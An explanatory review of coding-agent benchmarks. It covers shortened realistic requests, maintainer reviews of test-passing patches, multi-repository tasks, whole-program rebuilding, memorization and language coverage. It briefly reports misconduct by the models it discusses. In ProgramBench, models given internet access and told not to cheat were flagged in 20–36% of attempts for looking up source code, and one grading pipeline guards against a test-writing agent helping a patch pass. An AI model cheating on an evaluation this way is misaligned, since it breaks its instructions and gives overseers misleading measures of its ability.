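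Kim and colleagues tested seven models on shortened instructions that matched the mix of information in real requests. All seven did worse than on the original instructions, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average loss was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. The test did not include the strongest models of the time, which may be better at inferring the missing information.

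The ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but the evidence that this was more than chance is weak. Its average score went from 1.0 point below Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 above. The researchers also compared the models by counting a task as solved if the model solved it in at least two of three runs. On that measure, they report that the gap between these two models shifted by 3.7 points, a statistically significant change (p = 0.04). But seven models form 21 pairs, so chance alone would produce about one result at that significance level.

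The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models. On bug fixes, leaving out the expected behavior lowered scores by 8.0 points on average. Leaving out the reproduction steps, software versions and further context lowered them by only 1.8 points in total, which could be chance. On feature requests, leaving out the user's reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points, though one model accounted for about half of the drop. Casual wording made no consistent difference as long as the information stayed the same. A benchmark maker who only makes the instructions sound more like chat messages would therefore miss the most important difference, which is what information they contain.

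### Grading short requests fairly

Overly strict tests are a bigger problem when requests are short, because a short request allows more good solutions. Kim and colleagues kept the original tests, so a model that merges MySQL and mysql into one entry might interpret the short request sensibly and still fail. For tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the text they cut also included the benchmark's list of requirements, which describes the behavior the tests check. The models still received the function names that the tests use, so missing names do not explain the losses. But some of the failures were probably reasonable solutions to an ambiguous request, and the study does not separate these from mistakes.

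Unfair grading is a good reason to change the grader, but it doesn't justify keeping unrealistically detailed instructions. Snorkel AI wrote a realistic version of a SWE-bench Pro task to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue. The original 6,008-character instruction includes the names of the functions to write, the files to put them in, and even a rule to skip a book if Google returns more than one match. The realistic version is a 639-character chat message that doesn't name any part of the code.

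In Senior SWE-Bench, the company uses requests of this kind for 100 tasks based on pull requests from February 2026 or later. One task is to extend Harbor, a program for running AI benchmarks, so that a single test can consist of several steps. The original developer's version looks for the steps in a folder named `steps`, but a folder named `phases` would work just as well. No test written in advance can allow for every such choice, so the tests for new behavior are written after the model has finished:

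1. An expert prepares a general recipe, for example to check that the steps run in order and that the program combines their results correctly.
2. A second AI agent reads the recipe and the model's patch, finds out which folder name and settings the patch uses, and writes test scripts to match.
3. A language model reviews the scripts and can send them back for revision, or discard the attempt if the agent seems to be helping the patch pass.
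4. The final scripts run like ordinary tests, without a language model.

Snorkel AI also limits the tests to checking behavior the request asks for, conventions the rest of the codebase depends on, and general good practice with no sensible alternative. A model could fail for building a new login system when the project already has one, or for sending 20 million records in a single response, even if the request mentioned neither.

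As with ExpertCrowd-SWE, the reference solution must pass and an empty one must fail, here in repeated runs. Those checks would not reveal whether an agent that reads a patch before writing the tests has adopted the misunderstanding of the request behind that patch. Snorkel AI acknowledges that the method costs more and that its results vary somewhat between runs. To check that the tasks were possible, Snorkel AI also gave models versions with much more guidance, and the models solved all but about five. Probably few of the tasks are impossible, then, but the short versions may still lack necessary information.

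*SWE-Together* (2026) lets the missing information come out in conversation by turning recorded sessions into tasks in which a program plays the user. This is closer to how people work with agents. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analyzed, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users corrected, rejected or interrupted its work in about half. A benchmark with a single instruction, long or short, leaves out this exchange.

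### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

Project maintainers can refuse a patch that passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a review in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest judged 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models wrote these patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also judged 47 of the original human fixes, and were not told who or what had written each patch.

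The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 points below test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

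The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. The 68% has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 7 points, which METR's margins of error leave out. The published averages would imply a gap of about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%, which is substantial in either case.

Maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests:

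- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke something else in the project.
- The patch did not properly fix the bug.

The reasons for rejection differed between models. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than the Claude models' patches. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone.

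The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another reviewed all the pytest patches, so these figures may reflect how strict each reviewer was more than differences between the projects.

The comparison with human fixes also puts the models at a disadvantage, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The review was lenient in one respect, because the maintainers ignored missing tests even though a project would normally require tests. The results are also weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

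METR's reviewers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for only one of the 27 tasks. This appears to conflict with the audits that found faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified. But the sample was small and not random, and a maintainer may reject a patch for poor code even if it fixes the bug.

Baumann and colleagues measured acceptance more broadly but more crudely, by tracing each line that agents wrote. They found that 59.4% of the lines ended up in the code that developers saved to their projects, and that developers deleted most of the rest. Developers may delete working code after a change of plan or keep bad code without reading it, so this figure is not an acceptance rate in METR's sense.

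### Putting maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cognition benchmark in which maintainers instead wrote down their standards in advance. More than 20 maintainers prepared 150 tasks for 36 projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the model also receives the project's rules for tests and style.

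The graders combine tests with reviews by a language model. They check whether the patch works, stays within the scope of the task and follows the project's conventions. They also check that the tests written by the evaluated model fail on the original code. As in ExpertCrowd-SWE, a patch can earn partial credit, but failing any blocker (here, a criterion that the maintainer would insist on before merging) gives a score of zero.

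One task, in a C++ project, is to send all warnings through a new function called `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code of this form:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The user sees the right text because both commands currently print to the same place. But if the project later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the second line will still print to the old place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. In an actual review, the maintainer would probably ask for a small correction before merging the patch. FrontierCode therefore measures the quality of a model's first submission, and can give no credit to a patch that needs one more minute of work.

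When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The hard tasks and the strict standard both lower these scores, but the published results don't show how much each lowers them. Lu and colleagues do not report whether maintainers who reviewed the models' patches would reach the same verdicts as the graders. They state that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but Cognition did that analysis itself and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and the new version gives zero to a model that looks up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

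Snorkel AI publishes scores with and without a quality standard, which makes the effect of the standard easier to see. A "basic" solve passes all the tests. A "tasteful" solve must also avoid bloated code, follow the practices of the codebase and compare tolerably well with an expert's solution, in the judgment of a language model. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* gives both rates:

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves |
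|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% |

The quality standard reverses the order of these three models. However, the percentages are consistent with 95 graded tasks, in which case the first and last models differ by only three tasteful solves. The fall in every model's score is much clearer than the change in ranking.

### Who agrees to be recorded, and how soon habits change

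The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project, and none come from private company code. The collection also misses many failures, because a developer who abandons the agent's work never saves the session log with the code. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and were scored as zero, the average would be 58.6.

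The way developers use coding agents can change within months. In February 2026, agents wrote virtually all of the saved code in under 20% of sessions, and by late summer they did so in more than 50%. Developers kept 44.3% of agent-written lines in the collection's April release and 59.4% in the September release. Some of this change may come from new participants, since the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases. Kim and colleagues used a version with 5,851 sessions, about the size of the April release, so their 88% figure covers a few months of early use.

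*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that another tool, SpecStory, saved in 1,441 public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The two collections share no repositories, so researchers could label the requests in both and compare them to see whether these findings hold more widely. Both contain only public work, so a company that wants to know what its own developers ask for would need to sample their requests.

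METR warns that maintainers' standards for accepting patches could also change as agents write and review more of the code, so a benchmark based on today's reviews would need new reviews from time to time.

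## Levels of complexity, from single functions to whole applications

The tasks in HumanEval are single functions, those in SWE-bench are repairs to an existing project, and in some benchmarks from 2026 the model has to write a whole program. Larger tasks are closer to professional work, but benchmark makers mean different things by complexity. They use at least five measures:

- the size of the change, in lines and files
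- the time a developer would need without AI, which is usually an estimate
- the number of components that have to change together, such as a server and the app that connects to it
- dependence on outside services, such as a payment provider
- how many of the requirements the model has to discover for itself, from the code, from documents or by running the program

The number of lines or files a task changes does not determine how hard it is. When Python 3 replaced Python 2, `print x` became `print(x)`, so upgrading an old project could mean changing a thousand lines in a hundred files, but a conversion program makes those changes in seconds. One of the tasks that all ten leading systems consistently failed in Wu and colleagues' study requires changing only one line of Django, and the hard part is finding that line.

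Working time is a better guide to difficulty than line counts, but it depends on who does the work and with what tools. A developer who adds the parentheses by hand might need a day.

### Changes that span several repositories

Many organizations split their software across several repositories, and a change to one can break another. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 171 tasks from public projects that each require changes to at least two repositories. One task involves oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which passes web traffic on to other programs. When a user's session was renewed, several cookies were merged into one header, and the login failed. To fix this, oauth2-proxy has to keep the cookies as a list and Higress has to send each one separately; neither change fixes the bug on its own.

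The researchers checked whether each task needed a fix in every one of its repositories. They applied the developers' fixes in all possible combinations and ran the fail-to-pass tests on each. Two repositories give 2² = 4 combinations: neither fix, the first alone, the second alone, and both. The researchers kept the task only if the tests failed in the first three cases and passed in the last. The one task with five repositories has 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Anyone who claims that a task needs several components can run the same check.

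The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 100 of the 171 tasks in CrossSWE (58.48%). Its reported score on DeepSWE is 75.2%, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to coordination. CrossSWE tasks also involve large changes, with 56.1% changing more than ten files, compared with 6% in SWE-bench Pro.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of coordination. The researchers split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 tasks that each require changes to only one repository, though the model can still read both. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose to 64.55%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rose from 52.63% to 61.81%. Coordination therefore seems to lower scores by six to nine points at most, since some of the rise may come from the smaller tasks involving less code. GPT-6.1 Sol still failed more than a third of the smaller tasks, so most of the difficulty is in the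 individual changes.

This makes the researchers' analysis of failures seem less conclusive. They attributed 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures to mismatches between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces. If that share holds for all its failures, mismatches lowered the model's score by about 18 points, three times what it gained when only one repository had to change. Many of those attempts probably had other faults too, and a model that edits one repository must still make its changes compatible with the other.

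Some failures are simpler. *WideSWE* (2026), a similar benchmark, describes an agent that recognized that two repositories needed changes and then edited only one.

### Longer work and requirements to discover

The models in CrossSWE receive exactly the repositories they need. A developer at a large company may first have to find them or ask colleagues what the software is supposed to do. *SlackBench* (2026) tests this kind of search with 140 tasks set in reconstructed projects, where the facts are spread over chat messages, documents, code and the project's history. Some of the evidence is out of date or contradictory. Among 33 models and harnesses, the best scored around 80% and most scored below 66%. The model produces an answer instead of a patch, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can implement the requirements it finds.

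*SWE-Nexus* (2026) increases the number of functions and modules in a task. Its software removes code covered by certain tests from a working project, then combines several of these gaps into one task. The best configuration solved 37.8% of 600 tasks in one attempt. However, the removed code comes from the original project, so a model may reproduce some of it from its training data.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives the model a series of requests, each representing several hours of work, and has it build on its own earlier code. An early mistake can cause later steps to fail, so scores could fall from step to step because errors accumulate or because the later steps are harder. The researchers plan to separate these explanations by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones.

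These benchmarks provide little evidence about using outside services. Specific Labs says the work in Real-SWE often spans multiple services, but ten tasks are too few to show how much this adds to the difficulty. A benchmark maker who includes a payment provider or tax service usually has to simulate it, because the real one may change between runs.

### The effect of all-or-nothing grading

A program that mostly works can score zero on a large task, because the usual rule is that every test must pass. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements, each with its own test, and a model meets each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It passes 90% of the tests on average but completes only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of assignments. If the probability rises to 0.98, it completes 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%, so an eight-point improvement on individual requirements raises the score by 55 points.

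Real requirements are not independent, which narrows the gap between the share of tests passed and the share of assignments completed. If the 20 requirements form five groups that each succeed or fail together, a model that passes 90% of the tests completes 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of assignments. The gap is widest when a model leaves one small fault in nearly every task, and it disappears when every task is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

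Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists core and strict solve rates for a benchmark of 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol has a core solve rate of 70.92% (139 checkpoints) and a strict solve rate of 14.29% (28 checkpoints). Claude Opus 5.5 has the same strict rate but a higher core rate of 73.98%.

Which score to use depends on what happens to the code next. The strict rate suits software that will go into service without further work. If a developer will finish the code, the amount that already works matters, but the share of tests passed measures this only roughly, because ten tests may check variations of one minor option while a single test checks the program's main purpose.

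### Whole programs: ProgramBench and MirrorCode

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can rebuild complete programs. The model receives the user documentation and a program that it can run but not read. Without internet access, it has to write a new program that behaves the same way, in any language and with any internal structure. The model has to discover much of the specification by experimenting with the original. For example, if the documentation mentions an option but not what happens when the input file is empty, the model can run the original on an empty file to find out. Four models that the researchers studied closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions on such probing.

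Meta's benchmark has 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. An AI agent wrote the tests by running each original program on many inputs and recording the results, producing a median of 770 tests per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests exercised 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

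None of the nine models tested at launch in May 2026 fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within a week, Lieret (2026), one of the researchers, reported that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR and released in June 2026, has a similar design but very different results. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% at launch.

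| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the model can use while it works | none | about two-thirds, on average |
| Budget per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 1 billion tokens or more |
| Programming language | the model chooses | the task specifies it |
| Condition for a solved task | all tests pass | all tests pass |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at launch | 0% | 56% |

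The larger budget probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because the model submitted its program before reaching a limit in 98.1% of the ProgramBench runs. It couldn't know which tests it would fail, whereas a model working on MirrorCode can run the visible tests and keep correcting its program. MirrorCode hides the other tests so that a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. The choice of programs may also matter, but a score for "rebuilding whole programs" clearly depends partly on the feedback a model gets.

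The best-known MirrorCode result involves gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a developer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, and Epoch AI's own page both report the task as solved. According to a footnote on that page, the best version failed one of 2,001 tests, for a rarely used command, so it does not count as solved under the benchmark's rules. A program with an independent 1-in-2,001 chance of failing each test would pass all 2,001 only about 37% of the time.

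Larger programs were harder in both ProgramBench and MirrorCode. Models did better on ProgramBench's small utilities than on FFmpeg or PHP, and the order of difficulty was broadly the same for every model. On MirrorCode, every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. MirrorCode's public leaderboard now covers only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages, with a budget of 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper.

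Neither benchmark covers everything that makes an application complex. All the MirrorCode programs run from a command line, and both benchmarks cut the model off from the internet. A typical business application has web pages, user accounts, a database and connections to other companies' systems. A model's result on a 16,000-line toolkit is therefore weak evidence of whether it could make a change to an online shop, even when that change is a much smaller job.

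### Realistic applications are usually public

A good test application has been in use for years and has clear documentation and thorough tests. Such applications tend to be public and well known, so their source code is probably in a model's training data. The median ProgramBench program is 7.9 years old and has 22 contributors and 2,124 GitHub stars. Obscure programs would reduce the risk of contamination, but they are less likely to be well documented and tested, or to resemble software that many people depend on.

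Private company code avoids the conflict, but it is expensive to license and outsiders can't inspect it. Another option is to write the specifications from scratch. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has 186 tasks in which a model builds a complete repository from a new description and is graded with new hidden tests. Thirteen models scored between 11.7% and 67.7%. In a later review, a language model judged that faults in the task had changed the outcome of only 2.2% of attempts. Models can't have memorized a public original because none exists, although a new specification may still describe a familiar kind of program. New programs also lack the constraints that old ones accumulate, such as an eight-year-old design decision that developers have to work around because half the code relies on it.

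New tasks for well-known applications, like those in DeepSWE, keep only the answers out of the training data; the applications' code may still be in it. ProgramBench and MirrorCode instead assume that training on a program's source code is of limited use to a model that has to rebuild the program from its behavior.

### How far rebuilding limits the use of memory

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* introduces 50 held-out tasks of the same type. It argues that a model may have read a program's source code and still be unable to reproduce it from the program's behavior. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to infer that B is A. The analogy is loose, because a model that recognizes a famous program from its documentation can try to recall the code by name, without working backwards from the behavior.

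The programs that models wrote are better evidence. Yang and colleagues examined 207 programs that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, whereas the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Across all runs, models used the original's language only half the time. If models had been reproducing memorized source code, their programs would have been closer to the originals. However, a model can write new code that still reproduces memorized details, such as how the original rounds numbers or words its error messages.

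The researchers also forced models to use a different language from the original. The two Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. If copying had been the main source of success, scores should have fallen for every model. But the test is weak, because half of the runs had already used a different language, and a model that has memorized a C program may be able to translate it into Python.

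Near-zero scores on new benchmarks show that models could not recite complete solutions. Press (2026), another ProgramBench researcher, argues that these scores show that models do not memorize the answers. But under all-or-nothing grading, a model could remember most of a program, fail one test in 770 and still score zero. The argument also becomes weaker as scores rise, because the scores alone don't show how much of the increase came from memory.

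Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them. That is fair, but famous programs are often also large, so the failures may have more to do with size. Comparing programs of similar size with and without signs of memorization would be more informative.

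The evidence makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for success on these tasks. Models may still benefit from remembered details, which could be decisive when the last few tests cover unusual cases. A benchmark maker could measure this by changing the original program in small ways, such as sorting ties in the opposite order, and counting how often models still reproduce the old behavior.

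Blocking internet access is essential. When Yang and colleagues allowed access but told models not to cheat, a panel of language models flagged 20–36% of the attempts by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. The panel's members disagreed on 40–57% of those models' tasks, so detecting cheating afterwards is not reliable enough to replace preventing it.

### Dividing a task set into levels

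When a benchmark mixes tasks of very different complexity, its overall score depends on how many of each kind it contains. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) shows that such a score can hide large differences. Its smaller version draws 100 tasks from five existing benchmarks, and a different model configuration leads on each of SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench-Live and DeepSWE. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 65.4% of the tasks from SWE-bench Pro and none of those from DeepSWE. However, tasks that were never run also count as failures, so the zero may include tasks the model never attempted.

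Someone building a task set can avoid much of this by stratifying it, or dividing the tasks into levels and choosing a fixed number from each. They should first record all five measures of complexity for every candidate task, then base the levels on the measure that matters most for the intended claim. For a claim about the work of a software team, that might be a developer's estimated working time, with levels for under an hour, up to a day, and longer. On this scale, a one-line fix that took two days to find belongs in the top level.

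Evaluators should assign complexity levels before any model attempts the tasks. If a task is labelled "hard" because models failed it, models will score worse on hard tasks by definition, however complex those tasks are.

The other measures should vary within each level. If every task with several components is also among the longest, evaluators can't tell from a low score whether the length or the number of components caused it. Pairs of related tasks help separate the two, like the versions of CrossSWE tasks that require changes to one repository or to both.

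Each level needs its own score, with the number of tasks solved and attempted. An overall score can then weight the levels by their share of the work:

overall score = Σ W · s,

where W is a level's share of the work, s is the model's score on that level, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose 60% of a team's requests take under an hour, 30% take up to a day and 10% take longer, and two models have these results:

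| Estimated working time | Share of requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Up to a day | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| More than a day | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall, levels weighted equally | | 53% | 60% |
| Overall, weighted by share of requests | | 73% | 70% |

Model B leads if the levels count equally, and model A leads if they are weighted by their share of requests. If the team weights them by hours instead, with the three levels taking 20%, 30% and 50% of its time, model B leads by 54% to 41%. Readers can apply their own weights to the published scores for each level.

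Each level needs enough tasks to support its own score. *PersonaCodeBench* includes only four tasks from SWE-Together, so each one solved adds 25 percentage points to the score on that subset. For the top level, publishing a partial-credit score next to the share of tasks solved, as ExpertCrowd-SWE does, also helps.

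## Coverage of languages, runtimes and versions

A benchmark can cover every level of complexity and still test only one programming language. In *How Should I Build A Benchmark?*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 to show the need for HOW2BENCH, their checklist of 55 criteria for benchmark makers. They have since extended the review to 672 benchmarks.

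| | 274 benchmarks, to 2024 | 672 benchmarks, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Include Python | 58% | 61% |
| Include Java | 39% | 34% |
| Report no check of data quality | about 70% | 46% |
| Report a measure against contamination | about 20% | 20% |
| Consider how much of the code the tests run | 9% | 16% |

The 61% for Python is 409 benchmarks out of 672. The paper gives 71.5%, which comes from dividing 409 by 572, apparently an earlier total.

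Quality checks have become more common, but measures against contamination have not. Both findings depend on what benchmark makers wrote in their papers. Cao and colleagues counted any contamination check that a paper described, whether it was a crude string search or a careful investigation.

Python's lead began with the people who built the first benchmarks. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) point out in *MultiPL-E* that machine learning researchers know Python well and that it is the best-represented language in training data. Later benchmark makers reused the early tasks, and at least 15 benchmarks in the larger review build on HumanEval. Reusing tasks can pass on their faults. One MBPP reference solution calls `swap`, a function that exists in C++ but not in Python, so it crashes whenever the first of its two inputs is the larger.

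### The same tasks in several languages

The most direct way to compare languages is to give a model the same tasks in each. Cassano and colleagues wrote 18 small programs that each translate HumanEval and MBPP from Python into another language. The programs convert the function's name and inputs, the tests, the description and, where the language requires them, the data types. In the C++ version, for example, a "list" in the description becomes a "vector". The solutions don't need translating because the model writes them. Codex, the OpenAI model of the time, did at least as well in several of these languages as in Python.

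Translation loses some tasks and changes others. Five HumanEval tasks use types such as `Any`, which accepts every kind of value and has no equivalent in C++ or Rust. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the report on a coding model, MultiPL-E also omits three HumanEval tasks that don't fit its format. Python has both lists and tuples (lists that a program cannot change), but JavaScript has no standard tuple, so both become arrays and the model no longer has to distinguish them. The bigger loss is that translated tasks cover only what the Python originals tested, so no translated HumanEval task requires a model to manage memory in C++.

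*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation by using LiveCodeBench's contest problems. A contest program usually reads its input as text and prints its answer, so the same tests work in any language. *Multi-LCB* converts the LeetCode problems, which ask for a Python function, to this form. It tests 24 open models in 12 languages on problems from February to May 2025. The table shows pass@1 for four of the models.

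| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 40.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

Qwen3 scores three points higher than GPT-OSS in Python but 23 points lower in Rust, so a Python score can be a poor guide to which model is better in another language. The choice of problems can't explain this difference, because the problems were the same in every language. Ivanova and colleagues found the largest gaps between languages in models without specific training in several languages. They tested no closed models, and the strongest of those may have smaller gaps.

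Some of the gaps probably have little to do with knowledge of a language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, so a model that can solve a problem in one can almost certainly solve it in the other. The model may have had trouble with something incidental, such as reading the input, a risk Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge.

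### Tasks from each language's own projects

Mined tasks are closer to how developers use a language, but they differ between languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) contains 1,632 issues from 39 projects in seven languages: Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Two similar benchmarks are SWE-PolyBench, which covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages other than Python.

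Multi-SWE-bench covers 39 projects in seven languages, about five or six per language, and the projects differ in more than their language. For example, issue reports in the Java and Rust projects are generally longer, so a model that does badly on the Java tasks may be struggling with long reports. The benchmark also includes estimates of how long each fix would take a developer, so languages can be compared on tasks that take a similar amount of time.

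In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, mainly as training material. To check the tasks' quality, they drew 60 at random in each of five languages and had seven models attempt each one three times. The table compares the results with those on the contest problems, using averages calculated from the scores in the two papers.

| Language | Identical contest problems, average of 24 models | Different repository tasks, average of seven models |
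|---|---|---|
| Python | 48% | 24% |
| JavaScript | 36% | 24% |
| Rust | 33% | 21% |
| Go | 33% | 13% |
| Scala | 29% | 9% |

Scala comes last in both columns, so the models probably write it less well. The Go results are harder to interpret because models did equally well in Go and Rust on the contest problems, but much worse in Go on the repository tasks. The Go projects may be harder, or their tests may be stricter. The two studies also had only one model in common, GPT-OSS-120B. It did about equally well in Go and Rust in both studies, but this is weak evidence because it solved only 9.4% of the repository tasks in each language.

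Faulty tasks alone can produce a gap in scores between languages. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks labelled as sound with tasks labelled as having problems, such as tests that require an unstated name. The two groups had a similar mix of languages and sizes. In three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the sound tasks and 4% of the others. Suppose a model is equally good at two languages, with these success rates in both, but 20% of the tasks are faulty in one and 60% in the other. It would score 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 4 = 28% in the first and 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 4 = 16% in the second.

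*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) controls for the choice of projects when comparing levels of complexity, but not when comparing languages. It takes 58 working open-source projects in five languages and removes different amounts of code from each. The model has to write one function (2,324 tasks), one file (150 tasks) or the whole project (58 tasks with only a description, and 58 that add a skeleton of files and interfaces). The table gives the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that passed every test. For functions, the model used RepoCoder, a method that finds related code in the project. For files and whole projects, it ran in OpenAI's coding agent, also called Codex.

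| Language | Projects | Functions | Files | Whole projects, with skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 11 | 78.5% | 66.0% | 9.1% |
| JavaScript | 11 | 77.3% | 88.5% | 45.5% |
| Go | 12 | 72.2% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Java | 11 | 65.4% | 82.8% | 18.2% |
| Python | 13 | 42.1% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

Python has the lowest scores for functions and files but the highest average on the contest problems. The Python tasks come from only 13 projects, which may be unusually difficult or have unusually demanding tests, so the low scores are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is bad at Python.

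The projects' own tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines of code across all 58 projects, but only 31.3% in the Java projects. The Java tests would have let many wrong solutions pass, so Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more until the tests ran at least 85% of the lines in every project. This makes the languages easier to compare, but a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

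Identical tasks are therefore better for measuring how well a model knows each language, and native tasks for predicting how it will do on real projects. If both kinds show the same gap, as they do for Scala, the gap is much more likely to come from the model.

### Runtimes, library versions and services

Two applications in the same language may need different code. In Java 21, a program can get the first item of a list with `names.getFirst()`. In Java 17 that line does not compile, and the program has to use `names.get(0)`, which works in both. Libraries change in the same way. Since version 2.1 of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, this line rounds every number in a table:

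```python
prices = prices.map(round)
```

Code that calls `DataFrame.map` fails in pandas 2.0, where the function was still called `applymap`, so a grader using that version will reject a solution that is correct in newer versions. This is fair if the model could have checked the installed version and run its code. If the model has to answer without running anything, the instruction should state the version.

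Readers of benchmark papers can seldom check for this problem, because Cao and colleagues found that only 6.3% of benchmarks describe the computing environment in detail. Ivanova and colleagues list their versions, including Python 3.11, Java 21 and Node.js 20. But they used only one version of each, so their results don't show how well a model writes code for older versions. A benchmark maker can measure that by running the same task under two versions, after confirming that a reference solution passes under both.

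Automatic collection may also favor some versions over others. Badertdinov and colleagues prepared separate environments for Java 11, 17 and 21. An AI agent used each project's most recent task to work out how to install the project, and the team reused those instructions for its older tasks. An older task that needs a different runtime is therefore more likely to fail to install and be excluded. Installation problems also removed most projects. Only about a fifth worked with a single setup attempt, and incompatible versions often caused the failures.

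A language score can also depend on the build system, the software that compiles and assembles a program. In ProgramBench, the benchmark of 200 programs to rebuild, Yang and colleagues found that build system and language are closely correlated because each language has a dominant build tool. A low score in Java may therefore partly reflect trouble with its build tools. When Codex and Claude Code started from a skeleton in PolyCodeEval, each produced a version that built for only 3 of the 11 Java projects. Errors in the code, such as wrong imports, can also stop a project from building, so the build tools may not be the main cause.

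Frameworks matter for similar reasons. Django includes its own system for working with databases and Flask does not, so SWE-bench's 850 Django tasks are weak evidence of how well a model would build a Flask application, even though both are in Python.

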